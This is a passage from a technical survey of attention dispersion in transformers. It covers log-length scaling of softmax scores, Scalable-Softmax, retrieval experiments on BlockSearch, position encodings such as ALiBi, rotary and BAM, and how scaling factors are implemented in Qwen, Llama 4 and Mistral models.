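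These measurements qualify the paper's account, in which a growing softmax denominator overwhelms the right document. In the appendix, the logarithm of the competitors' combined exponentials falls by 2.57, while the right document's largest score falls by 11.4, from 25.3 to 13.9.

That fall must come from a change in the query vector, not in the keys. A document's keys depend only on its own text and code, and keeping the codes fixed across collection sizes changes the document's largest score by at most 0.17. The query vector depends on 19 earlier layers in which the query attends to the whole collection, so dispersion in those layers could have damaged it. The outputs of layer 19 also become less specific to the query, as the cosine similarity between outputs for different queries rises from 0.47 to 0.90.

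Gollapudi and colleagues didn't trace the loss to a particular layer. One could do so by saving the query vector from a run with 500 documents and using it in layer 19 of a run with 10,000. If the right document's weight rises to near a fifth, the earlier layers caused most of the loss. If it stays near zero, the closer competitors caused most of it.

### Repairs as tests of the diagnosis

If lost attention weight causes the failure, restoring that weight should restore recall, and a change that doesn't affect the balance between documents should not. BlockSearch's developers tried three such changes individually and one combination of them.

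A learned sink adds a constant to the softmax denominator. This multiplies all the weights in a row by the same factor, so the right document keeps the same weight relative to the others. If dispersion is the cause of the failure, a sink should therefore help little. Gollapudi and colleagues switch the sink off during testing, so their result mainly shows the effect of training with it. Leaving it on during testing made almost no difference.

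Log-length scaling multiplies the scores by a learned factor times log N, which increases the right document's lead as the collection grows. The third repair, routing, ranks the documents by their summed scores in layer 16 and restricts layers 17 and above to the 256 highest-scoring documents. Routing doesn't change the trained parameters.

The table gives recall in per cent.

| Version | MS MARCO, 5,000 | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 10,000 | LIMIT, 1,000 | LIMIT, 10,000 |
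|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 18.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Learned sink | 21.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Log-length scaling | 33.8 | 16.5 | 56.8 | 19.6 | 1.3 |
| Routing | 38.2 | 18.8 | 78.5 | – | – |
| Scaling and routing | 38.2 | 20.5 | 72.5 | 28.1 | 13.5 |
| Dense retriever | 38.5 | 20.2 | 79.5 | 6.1 | 2.9 |

(These are the figures in the paper's tables. For MS MARCO at 10,000 documents, the text gives 17.8 for scaling and 20.0 for the combination, a difference of five and two queries out of 400. For the combination on HotpotQA it gives 74.5.)

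The results match the predictions. Routing is the cleanest test because it changes only which documents the later layers attend to, and it removes nearly all of the gap to the dense retriever on both MS MARCO and HotpotQA. The extra documents in the later layers must therefore have caused most of that gap. Routing can't show whether the cause was their number or that some of them outscored the right document, because it removes unrelated documents and hard negatives alike. Adding only unrelated documents to the collection would separate the two, since the number of hard negatives would stay the same.

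The shortlist contains the right document for 96.2% of the MS MARCO queries at 10,000 documents. So the right document usually drops from first place but stays within the top 3% by score. Most of the remaining errors happen when the right document is on the shortlist and the later layers receive no more documents than in training. The dense retriever makes about as many errors, which suggests that these queries are hard.

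With 10,000 documents, log-length scaling raises the right document's median weight in the six retrieval heads from 0.18% to only 1.95%. But recall is 16.5%, so the model gets the median query wrong, and we can't tell from the median how much weight the successful queries needed.

LIMIT tests a different kind of search. Its documents are short biographies that list what a person likes, and a typical query is "Who likes Joshua Trees?" Each query has two right answers, and either counts as correct. BlockSearch had no training on such data and scores only 35.4% even with 46 documents.

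With scaling and routing together, recall on LIMIT falls from 50.1% at 46 documents to 13.5% at 10,000. Layers 17 and above never attend to more than 256 documents, so the decline beyond 256 documents must start either in the shortlist, which may omit the right biographies, or in the earlier layers, which still attend to every document.

### A correction that follows the number of items

A repair can also work without proving that the growing number of items was the problem. SharpDraft, the method that Park and colleagues propose for small draft models, allows a comparison on this point. It aims to keep the combined weight of the 32 highest-scoring items at the level it had at a reference length of 2,048 items. By the identity, F then has to rise by ln r, where

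$$r = \frac{N-32}{2048-32}.$$

Multiplying the queries by a number β slightly above 1 raises F by roughly F′(1)(β − 1), where F′(1) is the rate at which F grows with β. Park and colleagues replace this rate with a fixed value of 5, which gives

$$\beta = 1 + \frac{\ln r}{5}.$$

β stays at 1 below the reference length and never exceeds 1.65. It is 1.56 at 32,768 items. The rule needs no training and no measurement of the scores.

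The test used a draft model for Qwen3-8B on 30 competition mathematics problems and counted how many tokens the larger model emits per check. The final texts were identical under every setting, so differences in content don't affect the comparison. SharpDraft raised the average from 3.18 to 4.06 tokens. A fixed multiplier of 1.35, used at every length, reached 4.02, about 95% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require adjusting for the number of items.

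Some evidence still suggests that the number matters. The best fixed multiplier was 1.22 for outputs shorter than about 10,000 tokens and 1.49 for those longer than about 20,000, and SharpDraft's gain grew from 0.22 to 1.45 tokens between the same two groups. The best multipliers were chosen on the same 30 problems they were tested on, so the fixed rule looks slightly better than it would on new problems.

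A more exact version recalculates the correction in each layer during generation. In a separate set of runs, it reduced the average error in the top-32 weight from 6.2 to 2.4 percentage points, but raised the average number of tokens per check only from 4.55 to 4.67. Lost weight is therefore unlikely to explain most of the remaining disagreement between the two models. Like any rescaling, the correction can't help where a wrong item scores highest.

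The published medians imply that contrast in four of the draft model's five layers was higher on longer texts than at the reference length, which offsets part of the effect of having more items. BlockSearch instead lost contrast, and that loss was the larger part of its problem. Park and colleagues warn that their identity doesn't establish a cause in either direction, because the content, the positions and the set of top-scoring items all change as a text grows.

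### Position encoding as a separate cause

BlockSearch avoids new positions by design, but most language models number their tokens from the beginning of the text to the end. For these models, position encoding is still a serious alternative explanation for failures on long inputs. In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism*, Bianchessi, Aguirre and colleagues (2025) trained models with 120 million parameters and different position encodings on texts of 512 tokens, then tested whether they could find a number planted in a longer text. All the models in the table used log-length scaling, so its presence or absence can't explain the differences in their results.

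| Position encoding | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| ALiBi | 96% | 16% | 2% |
| Rotary | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| BAM | 100% | 100% | 98% |

ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the item's distance. If the penalty is 0.01 per token, an item 4,000 tokens back loses 40 points, more than the largest spread measured in Gemma 7B. A head with that penalty can't select the item however well its content matches, and sharpening the scores doesn't help.

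BAM, the paper's proposed method, raises the distance in the penalty to a power that each head learns. An exponent of 1 gives ALiBi. With a negative exponent, the penalty is large for nearby tokens and shrinks with distance. Some heads learned negative exponents, and a plot of one such head shows its attention concentrated on a distant planted number.

The difference persists in models with 1.1 billion parameters. On the same task at 32,768 tokens, the model with BAM finds every number and the model with rotary encoding finds none. BAM does better than the other encodings without log-length scaling, and adding the scaling improves nearly all of them. Bianchessi and colleagues conclude that good position encoding is necessary but not sufficient on long inputs.

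Their results also contain failures that neither remedy prevents. When the planted text was a long identifier instead of a number, the 120-million-parameter BAM model's accuracy fell to 0% at 4,000 tokens. In another version of the task, rotary encoding scored 52% at that length and BAM scored 24%.

Training length matters too. The 1.1-billion-parameter BAM model first scored 0% on a similar task at 51,000 tokens. After 256 more training steps on texts of 1,024 tokens, it scored 100% with the same position encoding and scaling rule.

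Average prediction error on long texts is a poor way to detect any of these failures. Bianchessi and colleagues tested a model with rotary encoding whose heads attend only to a window of recent tokens. Its prediction error stayed low up to 32,000 tokens because the next word usually depends on the words just before it. But the model found none of the planted numbers in inputs of 8,000 tokens.

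## Multiplying scores by the logarithm of the length

To keep a given attention weight, the highest score must exceed the others by a gap that grows with the logarithm of their number. A trained head's gaps usually don't grow with the input length n, so its attention disperses as n increases. Log-length scaling multiplies every score by a factor proportional to log n, which widens all the gaps at the required rate.

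### When a fixed gap is enough

Suppose a head multiplies its scores by $s \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of items and $s$ is a constant. At θ = 1, a competitor that scored Δ below the winner before the multiplication now adds

$$e^{-(s \ln n)\Delta} = n^{-s\Delta}$$

to the softmax denominator, relative to the winner's 1. With $n-1$ competitors at that distance, the winner's weight is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-s\Delta}} \approx \frac{1}{1+n^{1-s\Delta}}.$$

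If Δ is larger than 1/s, the exponent 1 − sΔ is negative and the winner's weight approaches 1 as the input grows. If Δ is smaller than 1/s, the weight approaches 0. If Δ equals 1/s, the weight stays just above one half.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) extends this to cases where the competing scores are unequal. If the highest score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1/s, its weight approaches 1 as the length grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by less than 1/s, every weight approaches 0, so a head whose scores hardly differ keeps averaging.

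In Nakanishi's example, the winner scores 3, all other items score −2, and $s$ is 0.43. The gap of 5 is well above $1/s$, which is 2.3. The table also includes a gap of 2, which is below $1/s$.

| Items | Factor s ln n | Gap 5, softmax | Gap 5, scaled | Gap 2, softmax | Gap 2, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.943 | 0.940 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.97 | 0.129 | 0.9996 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
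| 100,000 | 4.95 | 0.0015 | 0.999998 | 0.00007 | 0.17 |

With 10 items the factor is almost 1, so scaling changes little. With 1,000 items, scaling raises the winner's weight from 0.13 to more than 0.999. With a gap of 2, the winner's weight still falls as the input grows, but far more slowly than under ordinary softmax.

When $1/s$ lies between the runner-up's gap and the full spread, the outcome depends on how many competitors are close to the winner. If that number stays fixed, their weight relative to the winner's always shrinks as the length grows. Under ordinary softmax, a runner-up 1 point behind has 37% of the winner's weight at any length. With $s$ = 0.43, it has 5% at 1,000 items and 0.7% at 100,000.

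### Recognising the first symbol of a string

Chiang and Cholak introduced the factor in 2022 to fix a failure on a simple task. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1, a task they call FIRST. They trained each model on strings of about 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested it on strings of 1,000. None of the models was perfect on the long strings, and those trained at length 10 did hardly better than guessing.

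Their hand-built one-layer model, described earlier, suggests the reason. It is guaranteed to classify a string of length $n$ correctly only if the first symbol's score exceeds the others by more than ln(n − 1). Training on short strings rewards a gap large enough for those strings but does little to widen it further. A head with a gap of 2.2, the minimum for 10 items, gives the first symbol half the weight among 10 items and 0.9% among 1,000. In the trained models, the first symbol of a long test string received less weight when the training strings were shorter, which fits this account.

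Chiang and Cholak then multiplied the scores in every attention layer by log n, which corresponds to $s$ = 1. With this change, models trained at each of the four lengths reached perfect accuracy and high confidence on strings of 1,000 symbols.

In the one-layer model, a gap of 1 is now just enough at every length, because the first symbol gets a weight of n/(2n − 1), slightly more than half. For a string that starts with a 1 and continues with 0s, the output has the right sign but a size of only 0.00025 at 1,000 items. A gap of 2 would give the first symbol a weight of 0.999 at the same length.

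The same factor also removes the limit on confidence that Hahn proved, because his theorem assumes ordinary softmax. Chiang and Cholak show this in a two-layer version of the model, in which every symbol except the first has a value of zero. With log-length scaling, the size of this model's output stays between 1/4 and 1/2 at every length, so a larger output weight can make the model arbitrarily confident.

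They also tested English-to-Vietnamese translation, measuring quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. When the training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, scaling made no significant difference (32.5 with it, 32.6 without). When they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, scaling raised the score from 11.4 to 12.4. This gain was statistically significant, but the score was still about 20 points lower than when the lengths matched. Part of that gap is due to having less training data, because the models trained on short sentences had only about a third as much text.

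### A learned factor for each length

The derivation assumes that a head's gap stays the same as the input grows. In a real model the best factor might follow some other curve. Nakanishi tested this by letting a language model learn the factor itself. In every attention layer, the scores of a token attending to $n$ items were multiplied by

$$s\,p_n + b,$$

where each head learned its own $s$ and $b$. The 1,024 numbers $p_1$ to $p_{1024}$, one for each length, were shared by all heads. All of them started at 1, so the model began with no preference for growth. It had 162 million parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens in texts of 1,024 tokens.

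After training, $p_n$ closely followed a curve of the form $a_1 \log n + a_2$. This is good evidence that a logarithmic factor helps language modelling up to 1,024 tokens, but it can't show that the same curve is best at 100,000 tokens. The heads also shared the $p_n$, so the curve is a compromise between heads that may have worked best with different curves.

Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax drops the constant terms and multiplies the scores by $s \log n$, with one learned $s$ per head. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this adds 144 parameters. Implementing it only requires multiplying each query vector by $s \log n$, so the attention computation itself doesn't change.

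### Longer texts and planted numbers

For the main comparison, Nakanishi trained models of the same size and training length on about 419 billion tokens. Scalable-Softmax lowered the training loss (the average prediction error) by about 0.008. Larger differences appeared on longer inputs.

All models used rotary position encoding. Before testing them on texts of up to 20,000 tokens, Nakanishi slowed the rotations by raising the encoding's base from 10,000 to 500,000, without further training. The standard model's loss rose markedly in these tests, while the loss of the Scalable-Softmax models stayed low up to about 10 times the training length.

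Only part of this difference comes from dispersion. The new base also made the standard model worse within its training length, where the number of items was no larger than in training. Scalable-Softmax models got less worse with the new base, so the test measures resistance to both longer inputs and a changed position encoding.

In the more direct retrieval test, each text contained a sentence such as "The special magic Tokyo number is: 8106422", and the model had to give the seven-digit number for the named city. Nakanishi first trained the models briefly on question answering, then tested 1,000 texts for each combination of text length and position of the planted sentence. The standard model failed beyond short texts, while the Scalable-Softmax model retained high accuracy up to about 10 times its training length.

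Nakanishi also measured the total attention weight on the planted number's tokens when the model produced the first token of its answer. In 100 trials with texts of 8,000 tokens, even the standard model's best head gave these tokens almost no weight, while the best heads with Scalable-Softmax concentrated strongly on them. Across all the models tested, a higher weight usually accompanied a correct answer.

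These weights can't show how the standard model failed. The number's tokens may still have had the largest scores but lost weight because there were so many other tokens, or other tokens may have outscored them after the change to the position encoding. Telling which happened requires the scores, as in the measurements on BlockSearch.

One version of the model fixed $s$ at 1 in every head. It had nearly the same training loss and did about as well on long texts, but was noticeably worse at retrieval. A head can achieve the effect of any positive $s$ by scaling its query matrix, so the two versions can represent the same functions, and the difference in retrieval must come from how they train.

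### Why a constant term reduces the range

A version that multiplied the scores by $s \log n + b$, based on the probe's results, had the lowest training loss. Scalable-Softmax without the constant $b$ did better on long texts and much better at retrieval, but the version with $b$ still beat the standard model at both.

The formula suggests why. In a text of 1,024 tokens, half the tokens attend to between 513 and 1,024 items, where ln n rises only from 6.2 to 6.9. Training therefore does little to favor a factor that comes from $s \log n$ over one that comes from $b$. Beyond the training length, only the $s \log n$ part keeps growing.

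Consider three heads that all multiply their scores by 1 at 1,024 items and have a gap of 8 over equal competitors. Each gives its winner a weight of 0.74 at that length. At 10,240 items the weights differ:

| Source of the factor | Factor at 10,240 items | Winner's weight |
|---|---|---|
| All from s log n | 1.33 | 0.81 |
| Half from s log n, half from b | 1.17 | 0.52 |
| All from b (ordinary softmax) | 1 | 0.23 |

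The corresponding models rank in the same order in Nakanishi's retrieval test. Halving $s$ also doubles the gap the top score needs for attention to stay sharp at every length, here from 6.9 to 13.9.

The constant plausibly lowers the training loss because it lets each head learn how fast its factor grows, including not at all. A head that works best with ordinary softmax can set $s$ to 0 and keep a fixed $b$, which Scalable-Softmax without the constant doesn't allow.

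### Switching a trained model

Retraining a large language model just to change its attention would be expensive, so Nakanishi also tried adding the factor to models that had started training with ordinary softmax. One model received it after training had finished, and another for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps.

Switching to Scalable-Softmax after training improved retrieval substantially, but retrieval was still noticeably worse than in the model that had used Scalable-Softmax from the start. The switch also raised the loss on short texts. Switching for the last eighth of training brought the loss on long texts close to that of the model that had used it from the start, but retrieval was only slightly better than with the switch after training.

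The damage to short texts follows from the choice of $s$. Nakanishi set it to 0.168, the inverse of the average of log n over the training length, so that the factor would average 1. With this value, the factor equals 1 only near 380 items. A token that attends to 10 items has its scores multiplied by 0.39, and one that attends to 100 items by 0.77. The network was trained with the original scores, so its attention at these lengths is much flatter than it was in training. At 1,024 items the factor is 1.16, which makes attention sharper than it was in training.

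A factor that equals 1 up to the training length and grows only beyond it avoids this damage.

### Scaling in released models

Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, used such a factor in 2023. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the first Qwen models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens and applied what the report calls LogN-Scaling only when running on longer ones. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026), which tests two Qwen chat models, writes the factor as

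$$\max\left(1, \frac{\ln n}{\ln n_{\text{train}}}\right),$$

apart from an exponent that it varies. Here $n_{\text{train}}$ is the training length.

This formula sets $s$ to $1/\ln n_{\text{train}}$, so the winner needs a gap of $\ln n_{\text{train}}$ over equal competitors for attention to stay sharp at every length. By the gap formula, the same gap gives the winner half the weight at the training length. If a head gives its winner more than half the weight at that length, the winner's share will hold or increase on longer inputs, but if it gives less than half, the share will keep shrinking despite the scaling.

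The Qwen report measures the effect on academic papers by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction error, so lower is better. These are its results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.78 | 39.35 | 469.81 | 2645.09 |
| Adjusted position encoding | 3.78 | 3.59 | 3.66 | 5.71 |
| Adjusted position encoding and log-length scaling | 3.78 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 4.62 |

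Nearly all of the improvement came from adjusting the position encoding. Scaling made almost no difference at 4,096 tokens but a clear difference at 16,384, where the scaling factor is 1.27. These figures measure average prediction error, so they don't show how well Qwen retrieved distant information.

Meta's Llama 4 uses a similar factor. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a summary of Meta's disclosures, reports that the Scout model mixes attention layers that have rotary position encoding with layers that have none, and rescales attention when the model runs. The code in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, contains the formula. For the $i$-th token of a text, the factor is

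$$1 + 0.1\,\ln\left(1 + \left\lfloor \frac{i}{8192} \right\rfloor\right),$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The factor is therefore 1 for the first 8,191 tokens and then rises in small steps, to 1.28 at 131,072 tokens and 1.49 at about a million.

According to a comment in the code, which cites Nakanishi's paper, the function leaves short texts unaffected. The formula is close to Qwen's. With a training length of 8,192, Qwen's factor is $1 + 0.111\,\ln(n/8192)$, so Llama 4's grows about a tenth more slowly. For a winner to get half the weight against equal competitors, the gap must be 9.0 at 8,191 tokens, just before the first step, and 9.4 at ten million. Without scaling, the gap at ten million would have to be 16.1.

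Llama 4 scales the scores only in layers without position encoding, which by default make up one layer in four, according to the *Llama4* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used model library. The default attention chunk size is 8,192 tokens. If the layers with rotary encoding attend only within such chunks, the number of items each query attends to stops growing at that length, so these layers don't need the correction. vLLM turns the scaling on by default when the user allows texts longer than 32,768 tokens.

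Mistral adopted the factor in later models. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* for Ministral 3 lists a setting called `llama_4_scaling_beta`, which corresponds to the 0.1 in Llama 4's formula. *Ministral3*, a copy of that documentation, gives defaults of 0.1 for this setting and 16,384 tokens for the original length. If 16,384 replaces 8,192 in the formula, the factor is 1.22 at 131,072 tokens. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* lists Llama 4's scaling among the features that distinguish Mistral Large 3 from DeepSeek-V3, which otherwise has a similar design.

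The setting can be present without having any effect, so its value has to be checked to tell whether a model uses the scaling. On Hugging Face, a configuration file for a 40-layer model sets it to 0.1, while one for an 88-layer model sets it to 0, which makes the factor 1 at every length.

The documentation for NVIDIA's Mistral 4 code describes scaling the part of the query that carries position information. If the rest of the query stays unscaled, this can change which item has the largest score, so it does more than change the temperature.

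### One factor for the whole text or one for each position

Later Qwen models scale attention differently. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes the attention scaling from YaRN, a method for extending the length of text a model can use. The scaling factor depends on the ratio of the new length to the training length and is the same for every position in a text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also lists YaRN for Qwen3. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) had warned that such a constant factor may stretch the scores of early tokens too far, since these tokens attend to few items.

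Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, compared the two approaches in HypeNet. They made HypeNet from Qwen3 models by replacing three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a summary of fixed size from token to token. The remaining attention layers have no position encoding. When the model runs, the scores of the token at position $t$ are multiplied by

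$$\log_a(t+a) = \frac{\ln(t+a)}{\ln a}.$$

The factor is 1 at the beginning of the text and grows from there. Chen and colleagues choose $a$ after training by minimising the loss on a set of ordinary documents, and get values from 500 to 900 for their three models.

In the test, models had to find planted information in texts of increasing length. Without scaling, HypeNet did poorly on texts much longer than those in training. Scaling by a constant factor of 1.5 helped a fair amount, and the position-dependent factor helped most.

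The comparison includes only one constant. Depending on the fitted value of $a$, the position-dependent factor passes 1.5 at about 11,000 to 26,000 tokens and reaches 1.7 to 1.9 at 131,072. This is considerably stronger than the constant on the longest texts, so a larger constant might have closed some of the difference there, but possibly done worse on short texts. In the SharpDraft experiments, which did include a search for the best constant, that constant achieved about 95% of the gain.

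The formulas in use differ more in how strongly they scale the scores than in their form. The last column gives the amount by which the top score must exceed the others, when those are all equal, for attention to stay sharp at any input length.

| Design | Factor at 16,384 tokens | Factor at 131,072 tokens | Gap needed at every length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2023, trained at 2,048 | 1.27 | 1.55 | 7.6 |
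| Llama 4 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 10 |
| HypeNet | 1.43–1.57 | 1.73–1.90 | 6.2–6.8 |

The strengths aren't directly comparable as measures of quality, because training gives each model different gaps between scores. A model trained on longer texts may already have gaps wide enough for a weaker factor to suffice.

### Wrong winners and heads that should average

Log-length scaling, like any lowering of the temperature, gives the top-scoring item more weight even when it is the wrong one. If the right item is the runner-up, 1 point behind as in the earlier example, ordinary softmax gives it 37% of the winner's weight, and a later layer might still be able to use its value. Log-length scaling with $s$ = 0.43 and 100,000 items gives it only 0.7%. This limited the gains on BlockSearch, where the right document often didn't have the largest score in the largest collections.

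Scaling poses the opposite risk for heads that need a broad average. It has no effect on a head that gives every item exactly the same score, but a trained head that averages usually has small differences between its scores, and scaling enlarges them. The quantity $1/\sum_i \alpha_i^2$ measures how many items an average effectively draws on. It is $n$ when the weights are equal and 1 when one item has all the weight. For a long row of normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, it is about 37% of the number of items. Multiplying the scores by 1.5 reduces this to 11%, and multiplying them by 2 reduces it to 2%. The resulting average is much noisier because it depends mostly on a small group of items.

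*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* analyses a simplified model in which, if the factor is too large, each token attends only to itself and attention no longer moves information between tokens.

Scalable-Softmax reduces this risk by learning a separate $s$ for each head, so the factor can stay small in heads that average. Llama 4's code instead multiplies the queries of all heads in a layer by the same factor. Before adding such a factor to a trained model, it is therefore worth measuring both the entropy of the heads that average and the weight on the right item in the heads that select. If the factor differs from 1 on short inputs, the results on those inputs also need checking.

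Log-length scaling keeps attention sharp on the top-scoring item only if the gap between its unscaled score and the others doesn't shrink as items are added. In the max-retrieval experiment, the gap between the top two priorities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If the scores are linear in the priorities, the score gap shrinks at the same rate, and no factor proportional to log n can make up for it.

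## Choosing how fast to sharpen as the input grows

The inverse temperature β multiplies a head's scores. Log-length scaling makes β grow like log n, where n is the number of items, while other published rules make it grow like √(log n) or (log n)². Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 items log n doubles, so β grows by a factor of 1.4 under the square-root rule, 2 under log-length scaling and 4 under the squared rule. The first two rules come from different assumptions about the competing scores, and the squared rule comes from fitting real models.

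### What each rule assumes about the competitors

If the scores in a row are random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, β only has to grow like √log n. The largest of $n$ such draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean, which is 3.7σ for 1,000 items and 5.3σ for a million. The largest score's lead over a typical score therefore already grows like √log n. A sharp choice needs a lead that grows like log n, so β has to make up the remaining factor of √log n.

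Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, derive this rate for an untrained transformer with random query and key matrices. They treat a row of attention as a Random Energy Model, a system from statistical physics that assigns softmax weights to randomly drawn energies. Far below the critical scale, attention is nearly uniform and all tokens end up with similar vectors, which is called rank collapse. Above it, a few arbitrary tokens take most of the weight. At twice the critical scale, the squared weights sum to ½, the same value as if two tokens split the weight equally.

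The theory's critical scale is a boundary, not a recommended setting. The 60-layer models that trained well started below it, with residual connections strong enough to keep the tokens different. A head's scores are no longer random after training, so the theory doesn't determine how to rescale a trained head.

Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, also assume bell-curve scores, but with a different aim. They want the tokens 10 to 100 places back to get about as much total weight as those 100 to 1,000 places back, and so on. With their preferred settings, the score of an item $t$ places back is multiplied by

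$$a_t = \sqrt{1 + 2\ln(1 + t/10)}$$

and then lowered by $2\ln(1+t/10)$. An item 1,000 places back has its score multiplied by 3.2 and lowered by 9.2. The factor grows like √log t, but each item gets its own factor and its own shift, so the method can change which item wins. It is not a temperature for the whole row, and its square root says little about how fast such a temperature should grow.

The log n rule assumes that the competitors stay a fixed distance below the winner. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* makes this assumption exact in a model where the query, key and value matrices are identity matrices and every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ. A token's score with itself is 1 and its score with any other token is ρ, so the gap is 1 − ρ. With β = γ ln n, the behavior changes at the threshold γ = 1/(1 − ρ). Below the threshold, attention is uniform,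 and without residual connections one layer makes all tokens point in the same direction. Above it, each token attends only to itself. At the threshold, each token puts half its attention weight on itself, and a similarity of 0.5 between tokens rises to 0.8.

A relaxed version allows similarities anywhere between ρ₁ and ρ₂. Tokens move closer together if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ₁), and attention leaves them unchanged if γ is above 1/(1 − ρ₂). For similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, those limits are 1.25 and 5, and the theorem doesn't cover values of γ between them. Both limits are still multiplied by log n, but only because ρ₂ stays below 1 however many tokens there are.

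The squared rule has no such model behind it. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, extended the context of the LLaMA models by adjusting the rotary position encoding, and found that lowering the temperature improved perplexity further. For a text $s$ times as long as those in training, they multiply both the query and the key by $1 + 0.1\ln s$. The score is a product of the two, so it is multiplied by

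$$(1 + 0.1 \ln s)^2,$$

which is 1.46 for $s$ = 8. They chose the formula because it fitted the lowest perplexity on four sizes of LLaMA, without any assumption about competitors.

YaRN is weak evidence for a (log n)² law for two reasons. First, the squared term adds little at the lengths people use. At $s$ = 32, the factor is 1.81 with that term and 1.69 without it ($1 + 0.2\ln s$). Second, when Peng and colleagues tested 896 documents of 16,000 tokens, the best temperature was mostly the same at early and late positions. If the factor only made up for the number of competitors, a weaker one should have worked best for early tokens, which attend to few items. Part of the improvement may come from offsetting the changed position encoding.

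### Counting the competitors near the top

Tomohiro Hayase and Ryo Karakida show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the required rate can be read from the scores themselves. Let $N(t)$ be the number of items that score within $t$ of the top score, including the winner. They define

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}.$$

Only values of $t$ at which a new item enters the count can give the maximum. In practice one ranks the items, takes the gap $g_k$ between the winner and the item of rank $k$, and finds the largest value of $\ln k / g_k$. Suppose five items score 10, 9.8, 9.5, 8 and 5:

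| Rank k | Gap to the winner | ln k / gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.32 |

The close runner-up determines Λ, which is 3.47. At β = Λ, the winner's weight is 0.60. At a tenth of Λ, the winner's weight is 0.29 and the runner-up's is 0.27. At ten times Λ, the winner's weight is 0.999.

The theorem concerns rows whose length grows without limit. If β/Λ goes to zero, the difference between the two largest weights also goes to zero. If β/Λ grows without limit, the entropy of the weights goes to zero. If β stays near Λ, neither the difference nor the entropy has to go to zero.

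For the case of a small β, let Δ* be the gap at which the maximum occurs. By definition, $e^{\Lambda\Delta^*}$ items lie within Δ* of the top. Each adds at least $e^{-\beta\Delta^*}$ to the softmax denominator, in which the winner's own term is 1, so the denominator is at least

$$e^{(\Lambda-\beta)\Delta^*}.$$

If many items lie within Δ*, then ΛΔ* is large and every weight is small. If only a few do, ΛΔ* is modest and βΔ* is close to zero, so those few items all get nearly the winner's weight. In both cases, the winner and the runner-up get almost equal weights.

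For a large β, the definition guarantees that $N(t)$ never exceeds $e^{\Lambda t}$. The item of rank $k$ must therefore lie at least $(\ln k)/\Lambda$ below the winner, and it adds at most $k^{-\beta/\Lambda}$ to the denominator. The whole denominator is at most

$$1 + 2^{-\beta/\Lambda} + 3^{-\beta/\Lambda} + \dots$$

At β = 2Λ this sum is 1.64, so the winner gets at least 0.61 of the weight, whether the row has ten items or ten million. At 4Λ it gets at least 0.92. (The published proof uses an integral in place of this sum, which leads to the same conclusion with weaker constants.)

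If all $n-1$ competitors lie at the same distance Δ, the count jumps from 1 to $n$ at $t$ = Δ, so Λ is $(\ln n)/\Delta$. With Δ fixed, this is the log n rule. For 1,000 items and Δ = 5, Λ is 1.38, almost exactly the β at which the equal-competitor formula gives the winner half the weight.

The same definition gives the other rates for other patterns of scores. For normally distributed scores, the number within t of the maximum grows roughly as $e^{t\sqrt{2\ln n}/\sigma}$, so Λ grows like √log n. If the competitors all have the same score, and its gap from the top score shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, Λ grows like (log n)². If two items tie for the top score, Λ is infinite because no temperature can separate them.

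### Scores spread evenly over a fixed range

A row whose scores are spread evenly between a fixed minimum and maximum needs a much faster rate than any of the three rules provides. The following calculation, which is not from any of the papers, applies the definition of Λ to this case.

Let $n$ scores be equally spaced over a range $R$. The runner-up lies $R/(n-1)$ below the winner, and the item of rank $k$ lies $k-1$ times as far below. The ratio $\ln k / g_k$ is largest for the runner-up, so

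$$\Lambda = \frac{(n-1)\ln 2}{R}.$$

The inverse temperature β needed to keep the winner's weight fixed grows in proportion to $n$. On a long row, that weight is $1 - e^{-\beta R/(n-1)}$, which is one half at β = Λ and 0.9 at about 3.3Λ. The table uses a range of 5.69, the mean spread in Gemma 2B. Both rules start from the β that gives the winner a weight of 0.9 among 16 items.

| Items | β needed for a weight of 0.9 | Winner's weight if β grows like log n | Winner's weight if β grows like (log n)² |
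|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 404 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 16,384 | 6,630 | 0.007 | 0.025 |

When the gap between the highest score and its nearest competitor shrinks like $1/n$, the scores must be multiplied by a factor that grows at least as fast as $n$ to keep the gap from vanishing. No power of $\log n$ is enough, because every such power eventually grows more slowly than $n$. This is also why hand-built models need a factor of $n$ to break ties between adjacent positions.

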